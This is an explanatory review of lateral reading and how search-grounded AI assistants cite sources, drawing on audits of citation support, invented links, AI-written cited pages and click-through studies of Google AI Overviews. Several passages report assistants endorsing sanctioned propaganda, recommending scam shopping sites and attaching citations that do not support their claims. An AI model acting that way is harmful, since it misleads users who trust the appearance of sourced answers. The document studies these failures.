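# Lateral reading for chatbot answers: whether search-grounded assistants lead users to check sources

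## Lateral reading, vertical reading and four ways to treat a chatbot answer

Lateral reading means leaving a web page to find out from other sources whether the page and its publisher can be trusted. Vertical reading means staying on the page and judging it by what it shows, such as its wording, design and list of references. Educators in the United States have built lessons on this distinction since the late 2010s, mostly to help students deal with websites that hide who runs them.

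The distinction between lateral and vertical reading now also applies to answers that chatbots and search engines write from web pages. These answers include citations, which are markers or links that connect a statement to a page. A citation could prompt readers to check the source, or it could discourage them from doing so because an answer with links already looks checked. Finding out which happens requires distinguishing three easily confused acts, which are seeing a citation, opening it, and investigating who published the cited page.

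### What the fact checkers did differently

The best-known evidence for lateral reading comes from Wineburg and McGrew's *Lateral Reading* (2017), a small observational study of 45 people judging live websites. Ten were professional fact checkers at well-regarded news and fact-checking organisations, ten were historians with doctorates and posts at four-year colleges, and 25 were first-year undergraduates at Stanford University. Wineburg's Stanford History Education Group had earlier tested 7,804 students, from middle school to college, and found them easy to fool (Stanford University, *Stanford scholars observe 'experts'*). This time the researchers wanted to know what skilled people do, and they expected all three groups to be skilled.

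The six tasks took about 45 minutes in total, and the working paper reports three of them. Participants thought aloud while they worked on a laptop. At the start of each task, the researchers reminded them that they could do whatever they would normally do, including following links, opening new tabs and searching elsewhere. Two coders scored the conclusions against a rubric. Both scored about a quarter of the data, and they agreed 92% of the time on that portion.

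One task concerned two organisations of children's doctors with nearly the same name. The American Academy of Pediatrics (the Academy) is the world's largest professional body of paediatricians, with 64,000 members and the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians (the College) split from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The College had an estimated 200 to 500 members, one full-time employee and no journal, and it advocated therapy meant to change people's sexual orientation. Participants had up to five minutes per site to look at an article about bullying and decide how far they would trust the site on the subject. The College's article advised schools against singling out any group of pupils as particularly at risk, although research cited at a White House conference had found that over 80% of lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender students had suffered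 verbal harassment.

A specific and correct description of a site earned two points, a vague description earned one, and a wrong one, such as treating the two organisations as equally trustworthy, earned none. Every fact checker got full marks on both sites and judged the Academy more reliable. Five of the historians would not say which was more reliable. Of the 25 students, 15 picked the College and five picked the Academy. Three students worked out that the two groups stood for different things, two of them after finding the information by chance.

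Checker C, as the paper calls him, reached his verdict in under two minutes. He spent eight seconds on the College's page, then typed the organisation's name into Google and opened its Wikipedia entry, where he read about the 2002 split and found links to critical coverage from the Boston Globe and civil-rights groups. After a minute and twenty seconds he went back to the article. He now read its line about not singling out any group as code for gay pupils and pupils of colour, and said he would never have known this from the article alone.

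Wineburg and McGrew call this opening move "taking bearings", after what hikers do with a compass. Before reading far into unfamiliar material, readers orient themselves, which on the web mostly means finding out who is behind the page. Lateral reading is the usual way to do this, and its name refers to the row of browser tabs that the fact checkers opened side by side.

In the task about the California lawsuit, participants read a printed 379-word news story from a Los Angeles television station and then had five minutes online to find out who had funded the case. In Vergara v. California, lawyers sued the state in 2012 on behalf of nine pupils, arguing that its rules on teacher tenure left some children with ineffective teachers and so denied them equal protection under the state constitution. A judge ruled for the pupils in 2014. The case cost more than a million dollars, and press reports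 often left out who had paid. The funder was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur who had founded an organisation called Students Matter. Participants who never found Welch scored 0, and those who found him only through a questionable source scored 1. The top score of 4 required a well-established source, such as the Los Angeles Times, and a second source to confirm it.

| | Fact checkers (10) | Historians (10) | Students (25) |
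|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on the College's site (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Average score on the Academy's site (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Average time before leaving the College's first page | 32 s | 88 s (two never left) | 100 s (nine never left) |
| Average score on who funded the lawsuit (0 to 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Average time to name the funder | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |

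According to the paper's abstract, the fact checkers reached better conclusions "in a fraction of the time". That is true for the paediatricians but not for the lawsuit, where they were the slowest group. They used the extra seconds for what Wineburg and McGrew call click restraint, reading down the page of search results before clicking on any. Checker D scanned the results for nearly 20 seconds. She skipped the first three, all connected with Students Matter, and a partisan site further down, and opened three news reports and Wikipedia. She found Welch's name after 50 seconds and then confirmed it in the Washington Post. One student found the name in only 34 seconds, on a site that the California Federation of Teachers had set up to argue its side of the case, and he never commented on whose site it was.

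That student's method gave him no way to notice if the site had been wrong, which is a reason to mark him down even though his answer was right. The overall test result for this task may be unreliable, because the paper prints the same result for the lawsuit and the College's website, which looks like a copying error. The comparison between fact checkers and students is probably safer to rely on (p = .016, meaning that a gap this large would turn up less than 2% of the time if the groups did not really differ). The paper reports no significant difference between fact checkers and historians on this task.

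### Why logos and footnotes misled educated readers

The historians question documents for a living, but they had trouble with the College's site because most of them read it closely and relied on what the College had chosen to display. They remarked on the official-sounding name, the logo, the .org address, the tidy layout and the scientific look of an article with an abstract and a doctor's name on it. One historian found the article "pretty reliable" because an expert had written it and it cited expert opinion, but she never left the page to check the author or the citations. The students relied on similar features, as well as bullet points, the typeface and the absence of advertisements. One student took the .org address as a hint of government money.

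References did much to mislead the historians. Seven of the ten commented on the list at the foot of the College's article, and several said that it made them trust the site more. Six of the list's ten entries were articles in refereed journals. The others were two Yahoo News blogs, an online dictionary and the Alliance Defense Fund. The journals were real, but citing them did not show that the College had represented them fairly, and there was reason to doubt it. Francis Collins, a former director of the US National Institutes of Health, had publicly complained that the College took language from one of his books out of context.

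Wineburg's later explanation is that historians carried over a habit that works in their own field. In a 2018 book quoted in MiddleWeb's *Teach Students to Read Like Fact Checkers Do*, he writes that overlapping safeguards in scholarly publishing prevent dishonest citation. An unfamiliar website has none of these safeguards, and anyone can type out a list of journal articles.

The working paper also gives a more general account, drawing on the representativeness heuristic described by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. This is a mental shortcut by which people judge what a thing is by how closely it resembles their picture of that thing. The College's site resembled a medical body's site, so readers took it for one. Wineburg and McGrew accept that people need shortcuts, since nobody has hours to spend on each question, and they count lateral reading as one. They consider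 it a better shortcut because it relies on information that the site's owner does not control. The shortcuts they call "weak", such as trusting a .org address, rely on features that anyone can buy or copy.

This also put them at odds with much of the teaching of the time. Schools and college libraries were giving students checklists, some with as many as 30 questions, that told them to look for a named author, a contact address or a page free of errors. The Stanford group noted in the education magazine Kappan that none of the fact checkers had used such a list or come close to asking its questions. The group argued that checklists may mislead students, which is plausible because the College's site would have passed most of these checklists.

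Leaving the page was not always enough, however. In the third task that the paper reports, participants had to find out who was behind minimumwage.com, a site arguing against higher minimum wages. It belonged to a research institute created by Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbied for restaurants and hotels. All ten fact checkers traced the site to the firm or its owner, but only six historians and 40% of the students did. One historian opened a new tab to investigate, but every result on the page was written by the organisation she was asking about. She added the word "conservative" to her search, got similar results, and went back to reading the site. Wineburg and McGrew write that lateral reading depends on knowing which outlets are which, knowing that the top result may not be the best one, and being able to put a search together.

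The study has influenced education more than a sample of 45 hand-picked people can justify. Wineburg himself called the group "the opposite of a random sample". The paper acknowledges that small samples exaggerate differences and that two or three times as many participants might have produced other results. Two of the ten historians, after all, behaved much like fact checkers. Participants also worked against the clock, with a researcher watching, on websites they had not chosen. Two of the three reported tasks used sites whose appearance was misleading about who ran them. Vertical reading is bound to do badly on such sites and would do better on honest ones. A more serious limit for anyone who wants to teach the method is that the researchers did not assign participants to read laterally. Fact checkers know more about news outlets and search engines than most people do, and an observational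 study cannot separate the effect of that knowledge from that of lateral reading. Trials that teach students to read laterally are better evidence on that point.

### From websites to cited answers

A search-grounded assistant is a chatbot or search feature that answers questions by retrieving web pages, writing a response from them and citing some of them. ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity can all do this. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the pages they cite on politics, health and the environment, calls them generative search engines. Google also shows such answers to people who have not opened a chatbot. Its AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries on some search result pages, reached more than 2.5 billion users a month in June 2026 by Google's own count, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* (2026). AI Mode, Google's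 conversational form of search, accounted for 6.8% of searches that October, according to data from the web-traffic firm Similarweb reported in Goodwin's *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (2026).

Answers of this kind lend themselves to vertical reading. They are fluent and orderly, with links where a scholar would put footnotes. Wineburg and Ziv argue in *What Makes Students (and the Rest of Us) Fall for AI Misinformation?* that judging content by how it looks and sounds is an even bigger problem with AI, which can make invented material persuasive. General advice to be critical may not help much. A commentary in Education Week (2024) criticized official guidance that tells students to "critically evaluate" chatbot responses. Students ask about things they do not know, so they are poorly equipped to notice when something sounds wrong.

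Nobody in the 2017 study saw an AI-written answer. A reader can usefully ask who is behind a website because it has a publisher, but the same question about a chatbot's reply leads only to the name of a technology company, which is little help in judging whether a particular sentence is true. The reader has to ask who is behind the pages the answer cites, or look up the claim elsewhere. Teachers have still begun to adapt the method to chatbots. Mah's *How do I fact-check AI search results?* offers a one-hour Stanford lesson that introduces lateral reading as a way to check what AI search tools produce.

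### Four responses to a cited answer

A person who has just read a cited answer can respond to it in four ways, and each can settle a different question.

| Response | What the reader does | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the answer | Reads it and goes no further | Whether it sounds right |
| Preview a citation | Hovers over or expands the citation without visiting the page | Which page the assistant cites, and perhaps a few of its words |
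| Open the cited page | Visits the page itself | Whether the page contains the claim |
| Read laterally | Looks elsewhere for the claim, or for information about the publisher | Whether the claim and its publisher deserve belief |

Accepting an answer without checking its source is often reasonable. Someone who wants to know how long to boil an egg gains little from investigating the publisher. Accepting a wrong answer is a problem that researchers call overreliance. It happens partly because checking sources takes effort. In the interviews and survey behind *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants repeatedly stressed that sources matter, but some admitted that clicking through to inspect them can feel like too much work.

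Previewing takes less effort. Many assistants show a source card, a small panel with the cited page's title, its domain and often a snippet (a short extract or summary). *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) counted hovering and clicking separately and found more hovering, so a study that combines them will overstate how many people reach the page. Previewing is a little like click restraint, since the fact checkers also read snippets, but they did so to choose between publishers on a page of competing results, and then they opened one. A source card shows a page that the assistant has already picked. It can still be a good starting point for a reader who searches for the domain name, and that reader may never need to open the cited page. Checker A, for example, had barely read the article she was judging when she worked out who was behind minimumwage.com,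 which took her a little over two minutes.

A real case shows the difference between opening a page and reading laterally. Nilsson-Julien reported in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) that the British think tank Demos took 50 claims from articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice and put them to five AI models in English, French and German. One claim was that Ukraine is short of electricity because of President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's cryptocurrency-mining ventures. Mistral Small 3.2, a French model, supported the claim and cited a supposed months-long investigation by the foundation.

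Suppose a reader receives this answer and opens the citation. The allegation should be there, since the researchers drew their prompts from the foundation's own articles. The answer therefore has citation support, meaning that the cited page contains what the answer attributes to it. The reader may well come away more convinced than before, because the foundation presents itself as a human rights group that exposes discrimination and censorship, much as the College presented itself as a medical body. A reader who read laterally would instead search for the foundation's name and learn that Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Russian paramilitary Wagner Group, founded it in 2021, and that the United States and the European Union have both imposed sanctions on it. The reader could not have learned this from the claim's wording or the accuracy of the citation.

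The Demos test doesn't measure how often ordinary users get such an answer, because Demos wrote its prompts around propaganda. Even so, 52% of the responses rejected or debunked the claims in some way. In 16.6%, the model treated the foundation's material as a legitimate part of the debate or endorsed it, and in another 30.9% it discussed the topic without telling the user that the source was under sanctions. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested an OpenAI model that was available only to developers and has since been retired, and Mistral likewise distinguished the raw model from its finished product. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), conducted with researchers from NewsGuard, tested popular chatbots and search engines on 30 questions based on false Chinese, Iranian and Russian narratives and found that the chatbots did surprisingly well.

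Conversely, an assistant may cite an excellent publisher for something the page does not contain, which is a fairly common citation error. Looking into the publisher would then falsely reassure the reader, and only opening the page would expose the mistake. A careful reader sometimes needs both checks for an important answer.

Opening a citation takes the reader out of the answer, but only to sources that the assistant chose. The citations are also not a full record of what the assistant used. *The attribution crisis in LLM search results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses about 14,000 logged conversations to study the gap between the relevant pages that such systems read and the ones they cite. A reader who opens five links and finds that they agree has learned only that five pages picked by one system agree. A page that contradicts the claim, or a newspaper's investigation of the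 publisher, may not be among them. The historian who searched for minimumwage.com and got back only its own material was in a similar position, though she could at least see that something was wrong.

To read laterally, the reader therefore has to start a search, and that search may now return an AI-written answer too. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants questioned a chatbot and could press a button to check on the web. The researchers first linked the button to a stripped-down search engine without AI summaries, but pilot participants abandoned it for Google. The researchers then linked the button to Google's "web" tab, which lists results without a summary on top, and recorded visits to AI summaries separately.

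## How a cited answer is made and what can be wrong with its citations

The assistant runs searches, picks a few pages from the results and writes an answer with citations. Errors can enter at each step, and the finished answer rarely shows at which step they occurred.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how a cited answer is made. The researchers collected chat histories from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, who had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it. The 171,264 conversations show which pages the assistants found and which they cited. The researchers also put 1,000 of the ChatGPT prompts directly to models from all four companies to compare the models on identical questions.

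### From a question to a cited answer

An assistant does not search for every question. Given the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3 searched for 140 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Companies give their models written instructions on when to search, which explain part of the difference. When Amani and colleagues gave an older OpenAI model, o4-mini, the more cautious instructions written for GPT-5.3, it searched for 478 prompts instead of 634, still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3. Without a search, the model answers from what it learned in training and usually has nothing to cite. In *Synthetic Sources?*, 8.8% of 2,848 answers had no citations, and the share was highest for health questions, at 11.6%.

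Searching does not always improve an answer. The researchers reran the prompts for which each model had searched, this time with search switched off, and an AI judge scored both sets of answers for factual accuracy out of 5. Searching raised GPT-5.3's score from 2.81 to 3.50, but Claude's fell from 3.41 to 3.29. That drop is probably too small to mean much, since the judge's scores were within one point of human raters' scores only 67% of the time.

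When an assistant searches, it first rewrites the user's message as one or more short queries. Nearly 80% of the donated messages had more than 20 words, while almost all the queries had fewer than 15. ChatGPT averaged about three queries per message and Grok between four and five. Later queries tended to add dates, places or names. Many of the words in the first queries came from earlier in the conversation, so an assumption the user made several messages earlier may affect which pages the assistant finds.

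The search engines behind these assistants return short lists, from about five pages per query on DeepSeek to 14 on ChatGPT. They also draw on different websites. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results on ChatGPT and Grok but were missing from Claude's. The assistants cited only some of the pages they found. The table covers real conversations in which the assistant searched. Its last column combines the paper's counts of links that came from search results and links that did not.

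| | Pages found per answer | Pages cited per answer | Share of found pages cited | Share of cited links classed as invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 28.4 | 4.0 | 13.3% | 1.9% |
| Claude | 16.6 | 3.5 | 19.9% | 1.2% |
| Grok | 40.7 | 0.7 | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek | 14.4 | 4.9 | 34.1% | 1.7% |

Grok's low citation count may reflect its app or data exports more than the model, because Grok-4.3 cited 5.7 pages per answer when the researchers queried it directly. Citation counts also depend heavily on the questions asked and on how a citation is defined. In *Synthetic Sources?*, where a program opened the full source list of each answer, ChatGPT averaged 14.7 sources. In *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, Zhang, He and Yao (2026) counted 6.9 for ChatGPT, 12.1 for Google and 16.4 for Perplexity.

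The model writes its answer from the pages it has found and what it learned in training, and its citations show only roughly which parts came from where. Amani and colleagues split answers into single claims and compared each claim with the pages. The citation directly after a claim supported it in 30% to 46% of cases. Some other claims were supported by a page cited elsewhere in the answer. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims matched only pages the assistant had found but not cited. At least 15% to 20% matched nothing it had found, and these claims also scored lowest for accuracy.

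A citation does not show that the model used the page. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that produce citations as they write from systems that add them afterwards. Google may do something like adding them afterwards, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), an audit of AI Overviews on health questions. The researchers graded the overviews against marking schemes written by physicians. On accuracy and completeness, overviews without sources earned 40.4% of the available points and overviews with sources earned 39.2%, which is no real difference. Two possible explanations are that the model writes the answer first and then looks for matching pages, or that it reads the pages but they add little. The researchers could not tell which was right.

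Zhang and colleagues tried to measure how much of each cited page ends up in the answer. They scored pages from 0 to 1 based on overlap in wording and how often and how early the answer refers to the page. Pages cited by ChatGPT averaged 0.27, while those cited by Google and Perplexity averaged about 0.06. The score is crude, and the paper belongs to a field that studies how to get websites into AI answers, but the results suggest that a long list of sources can include many that contributed almost nothing.

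### Links to pages that do not exist

The simplest fault is a link to a page that never existed. Amani and colleagues looked for such links with a test adapted from *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* by Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026). A program requests each cited address. If the website returns a "not found" error, the program looks for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. A copy shows that the page once existed. If there is no copy, the researchers class the link as invented.

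By this test, 1% to 2% of the links that ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek cited in real conversations were invented, as were a smaller share of Grok's. A similar or slightly smaller share of links led to dead pages. The test could not classify another 8% to 10%, sometimes because websites blocked automated visitors.

Even 1% to 2% may be too high an estimate for invented links. Of the 3,277 ChatGPT links classed as invented, 3,190 were addresses that its own search engine had returned. A search engine is unlikely to list a page that never existed, so many of these were probably real pages that disappeared before anyone archived them, though readers see the same error message either way.

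Rao and colleagues found higher rates, from 3% to 13%, in ten systems built mostly on models from 2025. The two deep research agents among them, which search in many steps and write long reports, had a combined rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the eight ordinary search assistants. The agents differed widely, with OpenAI's at 3.5% and Google's at 13.3%. Rao and colleagues used different questions from those in the donated conversations, so the lower rates in Amani's study do not prove that assistants have improved by that much.

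Invented links are also the easiest fault for developers to fix, since a program can test an address without understanding the page. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing their own links, the share of links that failed fell below 1% in each. But a working link is weak evidence that the page supports the sentence beside it. Onweller and colleagues tested 11 leading models as research agents and found that at least 94% of their links worked, but the cited pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims.

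### Pages that exist but do not support the statement

The largest audit of citation support in AI Overviews is *Measuring Google AI Overviews* by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026). Between March 13 and April 21, 2026, they sent Google 55,393 searches that were trending in the United States and received 7,583 overviews. An AI model split the overviews into 98,020 individual claims and compared each with the text of every page its overview cited. It found 11.0% of the claims unsupported.

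Most of these claims, 7.0% of the total, did not appear in any of the cited pages. For example, one overview listed Coachella music festival tickets as available on AXS, a ticket seller that none of its sources mentioned. Another 2.7% were contradicted by a cited page. One overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but according to its source, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Xu and colleagues write that someone reading only the overview "has no way to detect" such contradictions. For the remaining 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with each other, for example about the year of a film.

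The true share of unsupported claims could be lower. The program could not read cited pages on Facebook, YouTube and similar platforms. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Google overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Claims about weather forecasts and school closures also counted as unsupported when the cited page had changed before the program reached it. Human checkers agreed with 98 of 100 verdicts by the AI model, so misjudged claims are probably a smaller problem than unread pages.

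Other audits have produced much worse figures. Agnoli and colleagues sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that had citations. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 45% to 69%, because the researchers had to correct for a checking program that judged the citations more strictly than people did.

The AI company Oumi, which makes the program, had run its own test for the New York Times. Oumi collected overviews and their links in late 2025 and again in early 2026, and checked whether the linked pages supported each sentence. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the linked pages did not fully support 56% of the correct answers in the second round, up from 37% in the first. Google said the study had "serious holes".

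| Audit | What the researchers checked | Share unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Single claims from overviews on trending searches, against every page cited in the overview | 11% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Statements from overviews on health, against the pages cited for them | About 43% |
| Oumi, early 2026 | Whole overviews that answered a factual question correctly | 56% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Sentences in reports by 11 leading models, against each cited page | 23% to 61% |

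Google's product can hardly explain the whole gap between 11% and 43%. Both teams covered health, and in the trending searches only about 5% of health claims lacked support, though these came from just 74 overviews. Agnoli and colleagues point out that their questions were harder, averaging 44 words, and that they used a different kind of checking program. Difficulty seems to explain only part of the gap, since their results changed little when they looked only at the shorter questions, and results for the simplest questions were only about six percentage points better than for the most complex.

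The way of checking probably matters more. A claim in the trending-search audit passed if any page cited in the overview supported it, even when the link beside the claim led to a different page. The health audit also divided each overview into about half as many pieces, so a typical piece contained more facts that could be missing from a page. The health audit is closer to what someone will find when they click the link next to a sentence. The 11% is a better guide to how often Google's overviews contain claims found nowhere in their sources.

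More searching also made the research agents' citations worse. Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on the number of steps an agent could take from two to 150. The share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though nearly all the links still worked and led to pages on the right topic. The scoring was somewhat harsh because the program treated a citation at the end of a passage as the source for every uncited sentence before it, though it may have applied to only some of them. That would lower the scores at every search depth, so it would not by itself explain the fall.

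An unsupported statement can still be true, because the assistant may have learned the fact in training or read it on a page it did not cite. In the health audit, how well the cited pages supported an overview was unrelated to its score on the physicians' marking schemes.

### Pages that support the statement but are poor sources

A citation can also lead to a page that contains the claim but gives little reason to believe it. This is harder to test directly than a link, so researchers look for signs of poor quality, such as AI-written text. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and collected 26,266 different cited pages. Their program could read 19,154 of them, and Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, flagged about 16% of these as likely or highly likely to be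 AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

The researchers first tested the detector, Pangram. It correctly classified 200 texts that people wrote before ChatGPT existed and 200 that the researchers generated with recent models. It did worse on 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material, missing 31% of them if all 105 were AI-written. The researchers also left out pages that Pangram rated only as "possibly" AI, so 16% is more likely to be too low than too high.

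A page written by AI is not necessarily wrong, and the flagged pages included some from the US National Institutes of Health's archive of medical papers. The figure is more worrying for the many obscure websites that assistants cite only once or twice, because their text may have been published unchecked. Pangram also flagged 28 pages from factually.co, which describes itself as an AI-powered research tool and acknowledges that it is not perfect. An assistant that cites such a page is using one AI system's output to support another's.

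The harm is clearer with shopping questions. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy about 151 brands. Risky websites, such as shops impersonating real retailers, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended shopping there and 9% warned against it.

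Whether assistants cite worse sources than a reader would find by searching depends on how far down the results the reader would go. Xu and colleagues rated the credibility of websites from 0 to 1 and found that pages cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.73, against 0.61 for the whole first page of results, where half of the links were to social media. But the cited pages scored slightly lower than the top three results. Agnoli and colleagues compared health overviews with the top five results and found the cited pages slightly worse on four of six quality criteria. The overviews relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and less on hospitals and government health services. For a reader who would have clicked one of the first few results, the overview's sources are therefore no better and may be slightly worse.

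### What a reader could notice in one answer

One question in the health audit came from a parent asking whether to call a doctor after her child bumped their head. Google's overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which was not in any of the pages it cited.

If the link had been invented, the overview would have looked the same, and the parent would have had no reason to doubt it until she clicked the link and got an error message. Without searching an archive, she could not have told whether the page had never existed or was no longer available, but either way she would have known that the citation was useless to her.

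In the real case the pages existed, so she would have had to open and read them. Finding a contradiction may take only one page, but showing that an instruction is missing from the cited pages means reading all of them. That is a lot to ask of a worried parent, and unsupported instructions are more common than contradicted ones. She might get an answer faster by looking up the advice somewhere else. From the overview alone, she could have seen only whether a sentence had a citation. Across the health audit, 20.8% of statements were factual claims without one.

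Suppose that the advice to keep the child awake did appear on a cited page, and that the page was an AI-written article on a website selling supplements. Opening it would only confirm the overview, as with the claim about Ukraine's electricity shortage. An unfamiliar domain name on the source card could make her suspicious, but she would not learn from it who ran the site. The page might not disclose the use of AI. Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 of the pages that Pangram had flagged and found no disclosure on any. She would have to leave the page and search for the publisher, or see what a children's hospital says about head injuries. The hospital's advice would help her whatever was wrong with the link, because it addresses what she should do for her child.

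## How often people open the sources in everyday search

In everyday searching, few people open the pages that an AI Overview cites. The best evidence comes from browsing records collected by software that volunteers install on their own devices. Unlike laboratory participants, these volunteers are mostly looking for things they want to know.

### What 900 Americans did after a Google search

The most widely quoted figures come from the Pew Research Center. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) describes how the centre followed 900 US adults throughout March 2025. They belonged to a panel that the polling firm Ipsos recruits from a sample of home addresses, so that the panel resembles the population as closely as possible. The participants visited Google results pages 91,121 times, from 68,879 distinct queries.

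The browsing records showed which pages people visited and when. To find out what had been on each results page, the researchers reran the searches on April 10 and 11 and saved the text of any overview, along with up to three of its sources. About 18% of the searches produced an overview. The researchers then sorted each visit by what the person did next. Going to one of the saved sources counted as opening a citation, going to any other page listed in the results counted as an ordinary click, and leaving the browser for five seconds or more counted as ending the session.

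People opened a cited source on 1% of their visits to results pages with an overview. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. They ended the session on 26% of visits with an overview and 16% of visits without one. On the remaining visits, about two-thirds of each kind, people searched Google again or went to a website that was not on the results page.

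Part of the gap could come from the queries rather than the overviews. Google showed overviews more often for queries that were long, began with a question word, or contained both a noun and a verb, and people may click less after such queries anyway. The researchers therefore used a regression to compare visits while holding these query features constant and accounting for how readily each person usually clicks. For plain keyword searches, an overview was still associated with about half the odds of clicking a result and 1.6 times the odds of ending the session.

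The regression table also shows that the difference in clicks was smaller for longer queries. The link between seeing an overview and ending the session was weaker for queries that began with a question word, partly because people often stopped after asking a question even when Google showed no overview. Differences between people were larger than any of these effects. Someone one standard deviation above the average in readiness to click had about five times the average person's odds of clicking.

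The regression could control only for what the researchers measured, and they did not measure why people were searching. Someone looking for a quick fact may trigger an overview and also have no interest in reading further. Chapekis and colleagues therefore do not claim that overviews caused the drop in clicks.

The 1% figure could be too low for three reasons. Google may have added, removed or rewritten overviews between March and April, so the saved sources may not always have been the ones people saw. A desktop results page highlighted up to three sources and put the others behind a "Show all" button, so the researchers missed anyone who opened one of the others. On a phone, the page might show no sources until the reader tapped "Show more". The figure could also be too high, because some pages appear both in the overview and in the ordinary results, and a click on the ordinary listing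 would have counted as opening a citation. The true figure might be two or three times as high, but that would still be low.

Google dismissed the study as having "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to the marketing news site PPC Land. 9to5Google reported that the company also said it sends billions of clicks to websites every day and had seen no significant drop in total web traffic. But if people were searching more, total traffic could hold steady even as clicks per search fell.

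### An experiment that hid the overviews

To test for a causal effect, Saharsh Agarwal of the Indian School of Business and Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University randomly assigned people to see overviews or not. Their current results are in the June 2026 revision of their working paper, *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience*. The April draft, *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, has slightly different figures but describes the design in more detail.

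The researchers recruited Americans through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Of the 3,710 people who started the first survey, 1,065 were included in the study. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome on a desktop computer as their only browser, and their browsing history had to show that they used the web for more than surveys. The researchers also removed 19 people who rated Google's search results for work.

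Each participant installed a browser extension and used it for two weeks between January 7 and February 10, 2026. For 396 of them, the extension only recorded what they did. For another 374, it deleted every overview before they could see it and moved the other results up. Over 95% of both groups said afterwards that they had noticed no change or were not sure. The extension sent the remaining 295 participants to Google's AI Mode whenever they searched.

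The first two groups made 68,089 searches, and Google produced an overview for about 41% of them. On those searches, overviews reduced organic clicks by 39.8% and raised the share of zero-click searches, those with no organic click, by 34.5%. An organic click here means a click on any unpaid link to an outside website, including an overview's own citations. Clicks on those citations were far too few to make up for the clicks lost elsewhere on the page.

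| | What the figure counts | With an AI Overview | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Visits followed by opening a cited source | 1% | not applicable |
| | Visits followed by an ordinary click | 8% | 15% |
| | Visits that ended the session | 26% | 16% |
| Agarwal and Sen | Organic clicks per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| | Searches with no organic click | 73% | 54% |

Two further checks make it unlikely that anything but the overviews caused the difference in clicks. On searches for which Google produced no overview, the two groups clicked equally often, as expected if the extension changed nothing else. After the two weeks, the researchers swapped the groups. Among the roughly 60% of participants who had kept the extension, those who lost their overviews clicked more and those who got them back clicked less.

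An overview's position on the page seems to matter a great deal. More than 87% of overviews appeared above all the other results, and removing one from that spot raised clicks by 88%. Removing one from further down the page made no measurable difference. The highest-ranked ordinary results gained the most, and clicks on the first one nearly doubled. But Google decides where each overview goes and may put them lower for searches in which people would have ignored them anyway, so the experiment doesn't prove that moving an overview down would restore the lost clicks.

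Almost three-quarters of searches were informational, meaning that the person wanted to learn something. People made 0.26 more clicks per informational search without overviews. The researchers found no clear effect for searches aimed at reaching a particular website or buying something, but they had fewer of these searches to analyze.

Agarwal and Sen's participants were desktop users who agreed to install tracking software for money, so the exact percentages may not hold for people on phones. The experiment also tested a shorter version of Google's overviews. Since August 28, 2026, Google has opened some overviews at full length without a click, which pushes the ordinary results further down, according to the marketing blog post *The AI Overview Just Swallowed the SERP*.

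### What the 8% is a share of

Agarwal and Sen write in ProMarket that citations in overviews produced "about 8% of all clicks". In an interview for Seufert's *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Sen put the share at "7 or 8%" and said this was higher than what he had seen from Pew. Neither statement makes clear which clicks are in the total. Radsch (2026) was the discussant when the paper was presented at a webinar. In *No Cure Without Evidence?*, she gives the figure as about 7% of outbound clicks on searches that showed an overview.

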